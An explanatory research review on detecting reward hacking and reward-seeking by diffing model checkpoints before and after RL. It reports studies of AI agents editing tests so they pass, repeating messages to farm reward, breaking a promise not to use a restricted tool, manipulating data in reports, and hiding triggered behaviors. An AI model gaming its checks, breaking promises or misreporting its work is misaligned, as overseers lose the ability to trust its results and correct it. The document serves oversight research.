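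It is hardest to show that RL created the tendency, because the checkpoint from just before RL may already have it, but too rarely for a sample to catch. *Physics of RL* presents a mathematical toy model in which reward-seeking reasoning can start out very rare and still dominate after training, provided the RL is diverse enough. The rarer the reasoning is at the start, the more diverse the training has to be. So even if nearly every transcript from late in training shows the tendency, RL may only have amplified it.

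### Duplicate messages in a game of Diplomacy

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a hack by tracking features over an agentic RL run. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-235B-A22B to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers compete for territories called supply centres, negotiating, forming alliances and often betraying each other. The model used tools to send messages, write private diary entries, submit orders and end a phase of the game. It received 1 point for each supply centre it gained and 0.02 points for each message it sent in a movement phase, so fifty messages earned as much as the basic reward for one centre.

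Yan and colleagues gave the transcripts to another model, Gemma 3, and used a published SAE with about 262,000 features to tag the text. They then looked for features whose activity on the agent's own words and tool calls rose or fell over 25 training steps. Because the features came from Gemma 3 rather than the model in training, the study compares the trained model's outputs, using SAE features to describe them.

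One of the features that rose picked out duplicate messages, which is unsurprising given the bonus. While checking this by hand, the researchers noticed that the model had also begun to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A second feature tracked these entries. Both kinds of duplicate became more common late in the run, and a simple text-pattern search confirmed the counts.

Yan and colleagues interpret the repeated diary entries as reward hacking that has spread to a similar but unrewarded action. If so, the repetition looks more like a habit than reward-seeking, because it earned no points. But the evidence comes from one successful run. The training also had no penalty for drifting from the original model, so the text might have become repetitive even without the message bonus. A second run without the bonus would help separate these explanations.

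The pattern search counted the duplicates from the transcripts alone, but noticing them in the first place is harder. A game takes about 50,000 tokens and a run has 3,200 games, so nobody could read them all. Yan and colleagues also had a language model summarise the games, but the summaries mostly covered broad strategy, such as alliances against Germany. Summaries tend to omit details like repetition. A person found the duplicate diary entries by reading, but only after a feature had drawn attention to duplicates.

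The features were less helpful to people in general. In a user study, 32 volunteers tried to tell which of two short excerpts came from later in training. Descriptions based on groups of SAE features improved their accuracy in 7 of 12 cases and reduced it in some of the others. Descriptions from the summaries improved it in 1 of 6 cases.

The same method gave an early sign that another run was failing. A feature for the tool that ends a phase separated the successful run from the failed one at step 6, but their rewards didn't diverge until step 9. Here too, a developer could have counted the tool calls instead, but would first have had to think of doing so.

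### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Reward-seeking is harder to find in transcripts because a model that seeks its grader's approval can behave identically to one that aims to do the task, as long as the grader rewards the right thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguishes the two by changing what the model believes the grader rewards.

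Capable models get suspicious when a prompt describes the grader's preference. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a conflict between a grader and users as a test and wrote its code the way the users wanted. Instead of putting the preference in the prompt, Højmark and colleagues used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers, all written as if some false claim were true.

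They made two copies of each checkpoint. One copy trained on documents in which OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other trained on documents with these preferences swapped. Each copy read about 20 million tokens, and the documents described only what people and graders prefer, so that the copies had no example of a model's behaviour to imitate. If R is the share of solutions that use comprehensions, the gap is

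gap = R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

A positive gap means the checkpoint favors the grader's preference over the opposing one. The opposing preference is necessary because models tend to assume that everyone wants the same thing. In an early experiment with only one preference, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership would want to follow the law, so it used comprehensions.

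Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, with no safety training. They gave every checkpoint the same extra training and compared how the checkpoints responded, which is an unusual form of diffing. They used three neutral choices of coding style and averaged the results over 14 coding evaluations. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow over RL, whether the grader was paired with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The gaps within pairs that did not include the grader changed comparatively little. Without this control, the growing gap could be explained by later checkpoints simply absorbing the documents better.

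The most worrying result is about honesty. In one evaluation, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. The documents set a grader that rewards finishing the task against leadership that wants honesty, or the other way round:

| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
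|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing, rather than honesty, multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in the run and about 68 late in the run. The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing changed little, while learning that it rewards honesty lowered the rate. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed the rate well below where it started, perhaps because they all made honesty more prominent.

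A search for remarks about graders might have missed the trend. In other evaluations designed to elicit reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about a grader at nearly the same rate, in 30 to 32% of transcripts.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. They trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to flatter the grader, users or the leadership, and on short Python tasks the measurement correctly identified whom each version had been trained to flatter. They also tested a version that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to hack its rewards. Its gap on comprehensions was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, adds that a second Redwood model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed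 far less. Redwood had already judged that this model had taken up hacking less thoroughly.

So the measurement tracks a real property, and that property increased in o3 during RL. This doesn't show that RL created it, because the early checkpoint already sided with the grader to some extent and had already been through some RL. The trend also varied between evaluations and comes from a single training run. Finally, the method can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal.

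### Why did Olmo 3 give a different answer?

Olmo 3 is well suited to repeating the experiment because its checkpoints are public. vigji (2026) did so during a course in AI safety research, in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, and did not find the effect. This is evidence that RL does not automatically produce reward-seeking, and it fits poorly with Meinke's view that today's models fairly consistently seek reward.

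The difference may come from the training. Olmo's RL was probably much smaller and less varied than o3's. If the toy model in *Physics of RL* is right, less diverse training should produce less reward-seeking. The models' training before RL also differs. Olmo's main reasoning models go through SFT and DPO first, and either stage could have established behaviors that a modest amount of RL doesn't change.

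Alternatively, the measurement may work less well on Olmo. It depends on the model having a clear concept of its grader to connect the documents to, and Højmark and colleagues expect that concept to be sharper in more capable models. Even in their own experiments, models often failed to recall the new beliefs in some environments. If Olmo learned the documents but never connected them with the coding task, the gap would be close to zero however much it cared about reward. To find out, researchers could deliberately train a version of Olmo to please its grader and check whether the measurement detects it.

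RL did change a related behavior in Olmo. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* cites earlier work in which Olmo 3.1's extra weeks of RL made the 32-billion-parameter Think model about twice as likely to remark that it was being tested. If the null result holds for that model too, then a model can notice a test without trying to please the grader. Højmark and colleagues make the same distinction, since a model can think about its overseers and then ignore what they want.

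vigji published the code, documents and outputs, and Ai2, which develops Olmo, has released four series of RL checkpoints, one each for mathematics, code, instruction-following and chat. It should therefore be possible to run the measurement on all four. This would show whether RL on code alone has an effect, though at 7 billion parameters these models may be too small to have much of a concept of a grader.

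### One large change or many small ones?

Whether a diff can find a hack depends partly on how training spreads the change over the text. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

log P(passage) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + …

If RL makes a passage ending in an edited test 1,000 times as likely, it adds 6.9 to this sum. The whole increase could come from one token, if the probability of opening the test file rises from 0.05% to 50%, or from 500 tokens of reasoning that each become about 1.4% more likely. Either way, the average over a trajectory of 10,000 tokens is 0.0007 per token, which is small enough to be lost among ordinary changes in style.

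A single large change is easy to find if researchers look for the largest difference in token probabilities and have a log that includes the decision. Logit amplification should also reveal it quickly. A crosscoder would probably miss it, as it misses other rare changes. With many small changes, no token stands out, but a direction that is slightly more active throughout the reasoning might show up in an average over similar logs. Removing that direction only at the edit would have little effect, because the earlier text would already have determined the model's decision.

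GRPO gives some reason to expect large changes at a few tokens. In the simplest case, the push that training gives to the logit of a sampled token is proportional to

A (1 − p)

where A is the score of the attempt and p is the token's probability. A token that was already 99% likely gets a hundredth of the push that a very unlikely one gets. Most tokens in a trajectory are nearly certain given what comes before them, so the direct pressure falls on the few where the model could have gone another way. The weights are shared, though, so a change made for one token spreads to others.

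When an agent reasons before it acts, researchers who compare activations only at the tool call could miss the difference between the checkpoints. Suppose the coding agent writes that the easiest way to pass is to change the expected answer, and then opens the test file. Given that sentence, the checkpoint from before RL would probably open the file too, so the two checkpoints would agree at the token where the hack takes place. They would differ earlier, in how likely each was to write the sentence.

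The hacks above probably fall at different points on this scale. The Diplomacy agent repeated itself throughout the game, which is why simple counts worked well. Breaking a promise is closer to a single decision, but nobody has shown how o3's change is spread across its reasoning.

### When a text search works as well as a probe

Activations are little help in finding a hack that is obvious from the answer, as a small experiment from July 2026 shows. A researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO on arithmetic and planted a bug in the checker, which also accepted the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. At first the model never exploited the bug, so RL had no hack to reinforce. The researcher then put the wrong answer in the prompt as a hint, added an example of copying the hint, and made the sums longer. Within about five training steps, the model copied the hint every time and its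 true accuracy fell from 64% to zero.

The researcher trained linear probes on the model's activations to separate hacked answers from honest ones. The best scored 0.998, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But a program that checked whether the answer matched the hint made no mistakes, and the size of the answer alone was enough to score 0.98. On the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything a text search could check, the probe scored only 0.565, which is too low to be a useful warning.

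A probe should be more useful when a hack is disguised, so the researcher changed the checker to require several lines of working. The checker did not test whether those lines were right, so the model could have written plausible steps and then given the hinted number. It hardly ever did this. Instead, it learned to do the arithmetic, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%.

This result comes from one tiny model on one toy task, with a single run of each version, so it is weak evidence about what a stronger model would do. But the reason for the failure is general, because RL can strengthen only behavior that a model already shows occasionally. A hack that RL has made common must therefore have appeared many times in the training transcripts. A developer who has kept those transcripts has the evidence, even without knowing what to search for.

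### Testing a diff where the answer is known

The best test of whether diffing can reveal a hack is to use models with a known hack and not tell the people doing the diff what it is. Several open environments could supply such models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* trains Olmo-7b with RL until it hacks and records the hacking rate at each step, so diff results can be compared with those rates. The reasoning puzzles in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* also produce hacking through RL, but the model answers in a single turn and the hack is obvious from the answer.

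EleutherAI's djinn, a library of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, looks the most useful for the coding agent. One of the easiest exploits only requires adding a particular string as a comment, and the problem descriptions contain hints that a model could use to work out the exploit. EleutherAI found that after fine-tuning on hacks, gpt-oss models also hacked more on exploits they had not trained on, whether or not the prompt asked them to. EleutherAI used fine-tuning, so a test of agentic RL would need new training runs.

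These runs could be done in pairs, with each pair repeated using several seeds. Both runs in a pair would start from the same SFT checkpoint and use the same problems and tools, but one would use a checker with a known weakness and the other would use the secure checker. Both agents would get better at coding, so a diff between the two finished models should mostly exclude that improvement and show the changes related to the hack.

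The researchers doing the diff would then have to name the exploit without knowing which of the 26 it was, or whether the pair contained one. Some pairs should have the secure checker on both sides, to measure false alarms. Another group should get the same time and computing power to read transcripts. If they find as many exploits as the diffing group, the activations have added nothing. Including hacks of different difficulty would also show where reading transcripts stops working. The arithmetic experiment could not show this because its disguised hack never appeared.

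### What changed, and why training favoured it

Even a perfect diff would show only that a habit became more common, not why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. The researchers, who include some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested the framework on several models and RL pipelines.

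The duplicate diary entries in Diplomacy show why the distinction is useful. In a simplified example, with invented numbers and without the framework's own formula, four of eight games contain many duplicate messages and score +1, and the other four score −1. Three of the high-scoring games also contain duplicate diary entries, and none of the low-scoring ones do. Games with duplicate diary entries then average +1, and those without average −0.6. Training would favour the diary entries because they happened to occur in high-scoring games, even though they did not raise the score.

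If duplicate diary entries were equally common in high-scoring and low-scoring games, their rise would need another explanation. For example, messages and diary entries may depend on the same weights, so that training one also changes the other. A diff of the two checkpoints could look the same in both cases, but scoring each tool call separately would remove only the first cause.

Similarly, test editing may have become more common in the coding agent because edited tests passed, or because it was correlated with something else that training rewarded, such as finishing quickly. Distinguishing these explanations requires the scores and transcripts from training as well as the two checkpoints.

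### How much is left for a diff to find?

On an optimistic reading, diffing can already point researchers to behavior they weren't looking for, as when a feature led them to repeated diary entries. Larger models will probably find hacks that are harder to spot in a transcript than a copied number, and a hack is easier to miss in a long trajectory.

A sceptic could object that none of these studies found a previously unknown hack by comparing the trained model's own activations. The Diplomacy features came from running a different model on the transcripts, and a pattern search gave similar counts. The reward-seeking result came from a behavioural experiment, and the one attempt to repeat it on an open model failed.

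Reward hacking itself is easier to find by searching the coding agent's tool calls for edited tests than by using a crosscoder. Reward-seeking is harder to detect this way, because an agent that leaves the tests alone only because it expects a grader to check will produce the same transcript as an honest one. A diff of activations might suggest which internal concept of a grader to investigate, but only an experiment that changes the agent's beliefs or activations would show whether the agent depends on that concept.

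## Does diffing miss changes that appear only inside a scaffold?

The coding agent edits a test only when it has a failing test, a tool that can edit files and a repair that has not worked. The scaffold supplies all of these. A researcher who runs the two checkpoints on encyclopedia articles supplies none of them, and may find no sign of the habit. The argument for expecting this has three premises:

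1. A comparison of activations covers only the text that researchers run through the checkpoints.
2. Some dispositions that RL teaches appear only when the text contains something an agent meets at work, such as a list of tools, a failing test or a long history of actions.
3. Ordinary text rarely contains these things.

If all three are true, a diff on ordinary text can miss such a disposition, however good the dictionary is.

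The result depends on the text used for the comparison, as shown by two studies of what appears to be the same model, Qwen2.5-32B after RL on mathematics with a recipe called SimpleRL-Zoo. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes an early run that compared several such models with their base models on XSTest, a set of prompts for testing when models refuse. The RL models' activations had cosine similarities of at least 0.9998 with those of their base models, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for distilled models, so someone who had seen only these prompts could have concluded that RL did almost nothing. Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, instead used competition mathematics, where RL had raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from about 8% to 25%.

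### Do some dispositions need a particular setting?

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, November 2025) reports that models that learned to hack coding tasks in the company's own RL environments also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Safety training with human feedback then made a model look aligned in chat-style tests, but it stayed misaligned on agentic tasks. A diff run only on chat prompts would leave out the agentic tasks where that model was still misaligned.

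Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) produced a similar split with SFT in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 25% on the same questions when a system prompt told the model to format its answer as a Python string.

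In another experiment, models were trained on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 examples of good chat behavior. Afterward, about 0.4% of answers under the coding prompt were misaligned, so the good behavior had mostly carried over from chat to coding. The models in these tests had no tools, and none of the training was RL. But an agent's RL tasks could easily contain a similar mixture, with a few weak checkers among many sound ones.

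The UK AI Security Institute's open replication of Anthropic's study found weaker effects. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes RL runs on four Olmo 3 and gpt-oss models in a coding environment that allowed three hacks, such as ending the program before the tests could fail. Most of the models learned to hack, but misalignment outside the coding environment was inconsistent. One of the most misaligned, an Olmo 7B model, misbehaved in 65% of trials of a scenario called Frame Colleague and in 4% of trials about disrupting a monitor. On two sets of general questions, 2.5% and 5.5% of its answers were misaligned.

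That spread suggests that the setting matters a lot. However, a control model that had the same RL without any working hacks also drifted towards misalignment, so the overall increase in this run was not clearly significant. The institute also gave the models no safety training after RL, so its results can't test the part of Anthropic's finding that matters most for diffing, which is that such training repairs chat behavior but not agentic behavior.

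A disposition can appear often in one agentic setting and rarely in another. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) includes two tasks in which an agent checks experimental data against a statistical threshold and writes a report. Models misbehaved in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission, often by manipulating the data, but in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. These were finished models, so the result doesn't show that training caused the difference. But a researcher who replayed only the grant renewal logs would have missed most of the misbehavior, even though those logs are agentic.

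### Does the habit leave traces elsewhere?

One reply is that training a habit also changes activations outside the setting where the habit appears. Narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in a model's activations even when it processes unrelated web text, although mixing other data into the training mostly removes them. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested a related idea on a model that had learned reward hacking through RL.

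Their method takes a suspect model and a clean public model, and trains the clean one to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary user prompts. The clean model should pick up the general effects of the suspect's training, but not a habit that those prompts never involve. Haselhorst and colleagues then run both models on new prompts and add up the mismatch over all layers:

mismatch = Σ (1 − cos(r, s))

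Here r and s are the two models' activations at one layer, on the last token of the prompt.

A language model wrote the new prompts, in 518 groups of ten, without knowing about any hidden behavior, though the researchers specified a few groups that were close to the behaviors they were looking for. The model tested for reward hacking was an Olmo 7B checkpoint from the UK institute's replication, apparently from the same run that scored 65% on Frame Colleague. Its largest mismatch was on the group of prompts that disclose how an automatic grader will score the answer, 8.9 standard deviations above a group of ordinary prompts. The comparison didn't need tools, a coding task or an example of the model hacking.

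This is encouraging, but the checkpoint's RL was almost entirely on tasks with graders. As Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge, the mismatch may reflect where training happened rather than a disposition to hack. Before RL, the checkpoint had also been trained on about 70,000 invented documents describing reward hacks. Unless the clean model was trained on them too, they could account for some of the mismatch.

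The prompts that revealed the change were also closely related to it. In another test, a model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter also stood out, by about six standard deviations. So researchers may not need the exact situation that triggers a habit if their text includes something similar. A large collection of user prompts probably includes some about tests and grading, which weakens the third premise. But similar prompts wouldn't help with a trigger that resembles nothing else, such as an arbitrary string of characters. They may not help much with a habit that depends on forty steps of history either, because the method looks only at the last token of a prompt.

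Developers can also train a model to show a habit only in a particular setting. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) describes models trained to show a hidden behavior only after a trigger, with a penalty for answering differently from the original model on any other prompt. That penalty applies to outputs, and it seems harder to hide a habit from a comparison of activations. When Haselhorst and colleagues penalized differences in activations while training the Harry Potter model, the strongest penalty moved the "Harry Potter" group from 1st to 86th of the 518 groups. But the model then produced its Voldemort quotes for only 13% of the prompts that should have triggered them, down from 100%. They tested this on only one hidden behavior.

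### One token in 20,000

Even the right text can hide a change if researchers average over all of it. Suppose a log of 20,000 tokens includes a failed repair. At the token where the agent chooses which file to open next, a feature for editing tests is 10 units higher in the later checkpoint than in the earlier one. On the other tokens, its average doesn't change. Over the whole log, the feature's average rises by

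10 ÷ 20,000 = 0.0005

A feature that rose slightly at every token would rank far above the test-editing feature, however many logs the researchers used. More logs would reduce the noise, but slowly. If the difference in the test-editing feature typically varies by 1 unit from token to token, the researchers would need 16 million tokens, or 800 such logs, for its average rise to reach two standard errors.

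The change is easier to detect if the researchers average only over the tokens where the agent makes a decision. If the agent chooses a file 20 times in the log, the average over those 20 tokens rises by 0.5, 1,000 times the original figure. The rise is the full 10 units at the one choice that follows the failed repair, and a single log is enough to see it. But the researchers would have to know that the choice of file matters. If they were worried about dishonest summaries and selected the tokens of the agent's final report, they would leave out the only token that changed.

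There are ways to select tokens without first naming the habit. One is to look for places where the two checkpoints disagree about what comes next. The Qwen Pilot Team measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p and q are the two models' next-token probabilities and m is their average, then

JS = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence measures how far apart two models' token probabilities are. It is 0 when the models agree exactly and can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69. On solutions written by the SimpleRL model, it was close to zero at more than 98% of tokens. With DAPO, a less restrictive RL method, it was close to zero at more than 83%.

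The few remaining tokens accounted for most of the benefit of RL. When the base model wrote the solutions and the SimpleRL model supplied a token only where the two disagreed strongly, changing about 38 tokens per solution raised accuracy from 8% to 25%. When the roles were reversed, about 29 tokens from the base model removed the whole gain. These results show that a change can be concentrated at a few decisions, although the decisions here were steps in mathematics rather than tool calls.

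On the coding agent's logs, the same measure might pick out the token that opens the test file. It might also pick out many harmless differences in wording, since the high-divergence tokens in the mathematics study included common words such as "the".

Another approach uses the task's own tests to find the important step. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, replay a successful coding trajectory, run the tests after every change to the code, and call the first step at which the tests pass the decisive step. They wanted to predict how well ten base models would perform as coding agents after further training, based on how probable each model found the actions in another agent's trajectories. Averaging over every step gave a rank correlation of 0.915 with later performance. Using only the decisive step raised it to 0.964 and corrected the order of two pairs of models,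 which is a modest gain with only ten models.

The method needs a successful trajectory and a way to check success. It could work well on the agent that edits tests. If the replay runs the same test files that the agent can edit, the tests first pass when the agent changes the expected answer, so the decisive step is the hack. Researchers would then find the hack without guessing it in advance. The method would miss a habit that doesn't affect the tests, such as leaving the edit out of the final report.

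### When one checkpoint continues the other's work

All of this assumes that both checkpoints read the same log, but when each runs on its own, its actions determine what it reads next. Liu and Qian, whose ALFWorld experiment measured reaching and finishing separately, developed checkpoint handoff to address this. One checkpoint starts a task, and either the same checkpoint or a different one continues from that history. With one SFT and one RL checkpoint, this gives four combinations.

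In ALFWorld, the first checkpoint has up to 48 actions. After each one, a program tries the possible next moves to see whether the task is exactly two actions from success. If it is, the program recreates that situation for each checkpoint, which then gets two actions to finish. If the first checkpoint never gets that close, the episode counts as a failure. TravelPlanner has no comparable way to measure the distance to success, so Liu and Qian stop the first checkpoint just before its last message and give the second up to four turns to complete the plan.

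The table shows how often each combination succeeded, with the checkpoint that started the task named first:

| Task | SFT, then SFT | SFT, then RL | RL, then SFT | RL, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, unfamiliar rooms | 5.8% | 12.5% | 48.3% | 79.2% |
| ALFWorld, familiar rooms | 5.0% | 9.2% | 43.3% | 65.0% |
| TravelPlanner, 1.5 billion parameters | 6.1% | 14.4% | 7.8% | 33.9% |
| TravelPlanner, 3 billion | 12.2% | 24.4% | 22.2% | 48.9% |
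| TravelPlanner, 7 billion | 20.0% | 29.4% | 38.9% | 58.9% |

In ALFWorld, each success rate is the share of episodes in which the first checkpoint got within two actions of success, multiplied by the share of those that the second checkpoint finished. In unfamiliar rooms, the SFT checkpoint got that close in only 13.3% of episodes. The RL checkpoint finished 93.8% of these, so the success rate was 12.5%.

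RL's gains in reaching and finishing therefore reinforced each other. Using the RL checkpoint to finish added about 31 percentage points after an RL start but only about 7 after an SFT start, because the SFT checkpoint rarely got close to finishing. Of the 104 SFT attempts that never got close, 102 were stuck repeating actions that changed nothing. When both checkpoints continued from identical situations, the RL checkpoint's advantage was 37 points in situations RL had produced and 50 points in those SFT had produced, so the larger gain after an RL start was not due to easier situations.

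The result held for two separately trained sets of models, but both came from the Qwen family. The two-action limit is also strict. In one example, the SFT checkpoint used its first action to look around and its second to walk to the right shelf, so it ran out of actions just before it could finish.

Logs from the earlier checkpoint may therefore lack the situations where training changed the agent's behavior. If the coding agent rarely got down to a single failing test before RL, its old logs contain few moments when editing that test would have earned a reward. A researcher who ran both checkpoints on those logs could miss the habit of editing tests, even though every log came from the right scaffold.

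### Which text should the checkpoints read?

Liu and Qian compared behavior, but researchers could cross checkpoints and histories in the same way to compare activations. Let h₀ be the earlier checkpoint's histories and h₁ the later one's, and let a₀(h₁) be a feature's average level when the earlier checkpoint reads the later one's histories. The difference between the two checkpoints, each on its own histories, then splits into two parts:

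a₁(h₁) − a₀(h₀) = [a₁(h₁) − a₀(h₁)] + [a₀(h₁) − a₀(h₀)]

The first bracket compares two checkpoints on the same text, so any difference comes from the weights. The second measures the effect of the text by running one checkpoint on two sets of text.

Suppose a feature for failing tests averages 0.2 in the earlier checkpoint and 1.1 in the later one, each on its own histories. If the earlier checkpoint averages 1.0 on the later one's histories, then 0.8 of the 0.9 increase comes from the text, because the later agent encounters more failing tests. Only the remaining 0.1 could reflect RL making the agent more sensitive to them. If the later checkpoint also averages 0.2 on the earlier one's histories, that 0.1 appears only in situations that the later agent tends to reach.

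This requires only that both checkpoints read every recorded history, token for token. The agents don't have to repeat the tasks. The choice of text still affects what a diff can find:

| Text | What it can reveal | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Shared neutral text, such as web pages | Changes that affect most text, and traces of narrow training | It may contain nothing that brings out an agent's habits |
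| Agent histories replayed to both checkpoints | Changes at a decision, on identical text | One checkpoint reads actions that it would not have taken |
| Each checkpoint's own trajectories | What each agent actually does, including in situations that only one reaches | Changes in the weights are mixed with changes in the text |

Neutral text works well as a control. In Anthropic's comparison of Claude Sonnet 4.5 checkpoints, for example, features for fake content rose on misconduct scenarios, while features barely changed on pretraining documents. Shportko and colleagues took half of their text from tool-use data, but those data cover only single steps, so a habit that needs a long history would not appear.

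An agent's trajectories show the differences that users would notice. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) compares an agent before and after training, using the same tasks, prompt and scaffold. In one software task, the earlier model used a function that it had not imported correctly, and when an error appeared, it changed the test setup. The trained model found and used the project's existing code for the job. In a library task, the earlier model wrote a partial list of 44 books, checked the list against itself and declared the catalogue complete. The trained model compared two versions of the catalogue and confirmed that both had the same 347 authors.

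The comparison focused on tasks that the earlier model failed and the trained model passed, so it was much more likely to find good changes than bad ones. It also doesn't show whether the trained model had become less likely to change a test setup after an error, because the trained model never made the mistake that led to the error. Researchers could test this with a handoff, giving the trained model the earlier model's history up to the error and seeing what it does next.

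Replayed histories are best for finding out what RL changed in the weights, as long as they include histories from both checkpoints. A feature that differs only on the later checkpoint's histories might represent a new disposition, or it might differ because those histories are improbable under the earlier checkpoint. Each checkpoint's own trajectories are more useful beforehand, for finding situations worth replaying.

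The three premises are therefore a good reason not to rely on ordinary text, but they are not an objection to diffing itself. The harder problem is that nobody can collect histories from every scaffold and every task. Behavioral tests have the same problem, and they don't benefit from the traces that a habit sometimes leaves on similar text.

### Learned by the model or supplied by the scaffold?

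A replayed history also depends on how the scaffold records it. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind checkpoint handoff) measured the effect of such details on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Adding a few instructions to the system prompt raised Qwen3-4B's score on multi-turn tasks from 22.7 to 37.2 without changing the weights. An RL-trained version scored 39.4, apparently with the improved prompt. Someone who compared that score with the original model's score under the default prompt would credit RL with 16.7 points, although the prompt alone had added 14.5.

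RL still improved the model on another benchmark, raising its score from 65.4 to 77.5 when the original and RL-trained models were both tested with the default prompt.

Other scaffold details also affected the multi-turn scores. Recording the conversation as separate messages instead of as one user message added about 6 to 8 points. Keeping the model's earlier reasoning in the history added about 2 to 5 points for reasoning models. Even changing the random seed could move a score by about 3 points. Gong and colleagues found that the template can also affect whether a model calls a tool at all. Researchers who replay histories for a diff should therefore use the same format for both checkpoints, preferably the one from training, and check whether the result holds in another format.

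Researchers can test both checkpoints with and without the scaffold to separate what the model learned from what the scaffold contributes. Suppose that after RL, the coding agent edits tests in 10% of failed repairs inside its usual scaffold, but never when a user pastes the same files into a chat and asks for a fix. If the earlier checkpoint never edits tests in either setting, RL has trained into the weights a disposition that the scaffold triggers. Diffing the checkpoints on logs from that scaffold could reveal it.

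If the earlier checkpoint also edits tests in 10% of failed repairs inside the scaffold, RL did not change the rate. The model might have learned to edit tests before RL, or it might be following an instruction in the scaffold to make the tests pass by any means. Replacing that instruction and repeating the comparison would help show which explanation is right.

Some behavior comes from the scaffold rather than the model. For example, a scaffold might include a script that replaces the expected answers with the program's output whenever a test fails. A broken program would then pass its tests whichever checkpoint was running, and a comparison of checkpoints would correctly find no difference.

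Memory is a more difficult case because it can change an agent's behavior without changing its weights. Suppose the agent once changed a test's expected answer and saved a note that this made the tests pass. The scaffold then adds the note to the instructions for every later task, and the agent edits more tests each week. Comparing checkpoints cannot reveal the note, but researchers could find it by comparing the scaffold's memory files from week to week with an ordinary diff tool. RL might also have made the agent more likely to write or follow such notes, which researchers could test by giving both checkpoints the same tasks and the same memory.
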